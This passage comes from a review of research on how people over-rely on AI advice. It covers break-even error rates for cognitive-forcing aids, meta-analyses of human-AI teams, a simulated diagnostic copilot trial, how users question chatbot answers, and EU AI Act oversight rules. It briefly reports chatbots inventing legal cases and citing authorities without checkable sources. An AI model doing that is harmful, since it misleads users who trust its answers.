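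### The break-even error rate

Suppose an aid raises people's accuracy by G when the AI is wrong and lowers it by L when the AI is right. It improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more often than the break-even rate:

break-even error rate = L ÷ (G + L)

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing had a G of 19 points and an L of about 5 points for choosing which ingredient to remove, so the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%.

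| AI's error rate | Mistakes prevented per 100 decisions | Mistakes caused per 100 decisions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 2.5 | +7.0 points |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 point |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 points |
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 points |

These figures don't establish that forcing would do harm at a 5% error rate. L is calculated from rounded averages, so it could be anywhere from about 3 to 7 points, which puts the break-even rate between 16% and 25%. The fall in accuracy could also be due to chance, and if the true L is zero, forcing helps at any error rate. But the result is less favourable to forcing for the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement. G was only 6 points and L again about 5, so the break-even rate was about 44%.

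G and L may also change with the error rate. People who rarely see an AI fail may check it less carefully, which would lower G, or reject fewer of its right answers, which would lower L. Some aids, such as the written justifications that Tao and colleagues tested, may have no L.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some are much worse than others. At a 5% error rate, forcing would prevent about one mistake per 100 decisions and cause about five, so it would be worth using if the mistake it prevented were more than five times as bad as each one it caused. Suppose an AI clears patients' scans. Accepting a wrong all-clear means missing a cancer, while rejecting a right one means an unnecessary second scan. If the first mistake is 50 times as bad, the break-even rate falls from 21% to about 0.5%. If the AI instead warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, rejecting a right warning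 is the worse mistake. If that is five times as bad as obeying a false alarm, the break-even rate rises to 57%.

A designer could also use the aid only where mistakes are likely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 40 of those are among the 100 answers in which the AI has least confidence. Forcing people to think about all 1,000 would add about 38 mistakes overall, while forcing them to think about only those 100 would remove about five. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the user's behaviour to decide when to step in instead, for example when someone pastes an answer without reading the task.

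### Time and habituation

An aid can improve accuracy and still take more time than it is worth. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. A gain of 1 point means one extra right answer per 100 decisions, which would cost 50 minutes of waiting. At a 50% error rate the gain would be 7 points, and each extra right answer would cost about 7 minutes. (This assumes that the three forcing designs work equally well and that people would otherwise not have waited at all.)

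Each extra right answer may take more waiting as people get used to the aid (habituation). Someone who thinks carefully about a prompt on Monday may click through it by Friday. If G and L both halved, the break-even rate would stay at 21%, but each extra right answer would take twice as much waiting. If only G halved, the break-even rate would rise to about 34%. Practice could also make an aid more effective, since people may get faster at writing reasons and learn which mistakes the AI tends to make.

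Short experiments can't show which of these happens. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 questions. Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent 15 minutes on 26 questions. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues worked over several weeks, but the suggested questions they received didn't improve their accuracy, so the study couldn't test whether a benefit fades.

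### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

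The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When the AI was better, people working with it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. People who were better than the AI improved by 0.46 standard deviations when they worked with it. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

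Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

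Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because participants in most of the experiments had no chance to learn. Participants were told the right answer after each question in only 10 of the 74 studies. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the performance of people working with AI and that of either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

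| | Effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback could make explanations more useful by showing people which features of an explanation go with wrong answers. But the last row is based on only 24 comparisons, and none of those studies randomly assigned people to get feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Shaw and Nave did assign feedback at random, and discrimination rose sharply, but they also paid the people who got feedback for right answers, so feedback alone may not explain the rise.

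People can also learn from feedback without getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Someone who discovers that the AI is more accurate than they are, and starts accepting all its advice, will match its accuracy but never exceed it. In three studies with question-by-question data, Berger and colleagues found that people moved toward a better AI over time when they had informative signals.

People often get less feedback in everyday work than these experiments could provide. A radiologist may not find out for a year that a patient they cleared had cancer, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. An aid that works only with quick feedback may therefore work better in software testing, where mistakes soon show up, than in hiring.

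### Low stakes and lay participants

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people online and paid them $2.50 each, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They excluded 49 people who had answered more than 55% of the questions by choosing to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. A dietitian with a diabetic patient would presumably be more attentive than paid online participants.

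Low pay for accuracy is common. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by online workers. Of the 88 that described payment, 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus, and five only a bonus. The remaining 36 mentioned only a base payment, which gives people no financial reason to check an answer. (The review puts this last group at 41, which doesn't fit its other counts.)

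Experiments like these may exaggerate both how much people overrely on AI and how much an aid can help, because a professional who already checks carefully has less to gain from a prompt to check. Some experiments also push people toward the AI. For example, Liu and colleagues told their 77 participants to use a chatbot and set a time limit that made the tasks hard to finish without it.

High stakes don't guarantee that people check AI advice, though. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted a filing citing cases an AI had invented. Studies of lay participants also don't always overstate how much AI would help experts. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

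### A diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors in conditions closer to real work. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons for them, and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran but the doctors did not see its suggestions.

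Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their lists included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time with it and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The assistant also ran in the background, so we can see how often doctors would have named its wrong diagnosis without its advice. Many studies of automation bias lack this comparison.

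| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| When the assistant was wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |
| Difference | 24 points | 25 points |

Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised doctors' agreement with them by about 17 points, whether the assistant was right or wrong. So the doctors seem to have gained because the assistant was usually right, and there was no sign that they could tell when it was wrong. The counts also imply that when the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis was right in 14 of 47 consultations where they couldn't see its suggestions and in 6 of 51 where they could. These numbers are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues found that the rise in agreement with wrong suggestions was not statistically significant.

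The assistant was wrong in 38% of consultations because the researchers chose difficult cases. With ordinary patients it would probably be wrong less often, but doctors would also need it less. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter.

Those two figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers called a case easy if doctors without the assistant had done well on it, but each case had only about three consultations without the assistant. Some cases would look easy just because those doctors were lucky, and doctors with the assistant would then seem to do worse. The same problem inflates the gain on hard cases.

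Consultations took 35 seconds longer with the assistant, an increase of 11%. For a doctor seeing 30 patients a day, that would add about 18 minutes. The comparison favors the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The consultations took place over seven weeks, but each doctor used the assistant in only about ten of their 20 cases. Its benefit seemed smaller when doctors had seen many patients in the previous two hours and larger toward the end of their 20 cases. Neither pattern was statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence about habituation.

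### How people question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied how people respond to chatbots when no researcher has set them a task. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to have recorded. A language model classified the users' messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

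We can't judge from that figure whether people question AI too little or too much, because the researchers did not score the answers for correctness. The figure also leaves out people who read an answer and left, or who checked it elsewhere without saying so. People may also be more likely to share a conversation if something odd happened in it.

The answers often sounded well supported but gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, while 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals was often mistaken, but even after a rough correction, the appeals outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. Users may have seen some sources that the saved records left out. Still, displays that link claims to evidence would address a real gap if people opened the links.

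In these records, checking means asking the chatbot, which may repeat its mistake. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers. They report that the people who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. A high rate of questioning is therefore weak evidence that people are catching errors.

Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth. This group included 14.0% of technical help conversations and 5.2% of writing conversations. The difference may be because users can tell at once that an answer is wrong when code doesn't run, but have no such immediate test for a weak paragraph.

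The same display can also be followed by different behaviour in different settings. In the publicly shared conversations, answers with reasoning traces drew more objections relative to requests for support than other answers did. In the recorded conversations, the pattern was reversed. The two collections had different users and AI models, so this doesn't show that traces caused either response, but it is a reason to doubt that one experiment on traces will predict how people react to them everywhere.

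### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education, criminal justice and medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to keep in mind that people may follow the output automatically or depend on it too much, which the law calls automation bias.

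These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

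In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. It also puts the duty on the provider, although the organisation using the system may contribute to the bias through how many cases it gives each overseer and how much time it allows. The Act separately requires that organisation to choose competent overseers. Breaches will be hard to prove because a regulator would often have no agreed right answer to compare with the overseer's decision.

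Researchers can't yet compare decisions before and after the duties apply, but experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The students in Tao and colleagues' study accepted many flawed suggestions despite a warning about mistakes, and faulty advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. Neither study had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some mistakes. Lord and colleagues found that telling people to be unbiased had no effect.

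Giving a person the final say does not guarantee accuracy either. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, and on average the human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. A society may still want a person to decide asylum claims, even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate on average, so that someone can hear an appeal and answer for the result.

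Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of wrong matches and rejects 5% of right ones. If they judge independently, together they will catch 64% of wrong matches and reject about 10% of right ones. Adding the second reviewer therefore catches 24 percentage points more of the wrong matches (G) and rejects nearly 5 points more of the right ones (L), which improves accuracy only if more than about 17% of the system's matches are wrong. It would be worthwhile at a much lower error rate if detaining the wrong person is far worse than missing the right one. But a second reviewer who can see that the first approved the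 match may simply agree, in which case the extra check would catch few additional mistakes.
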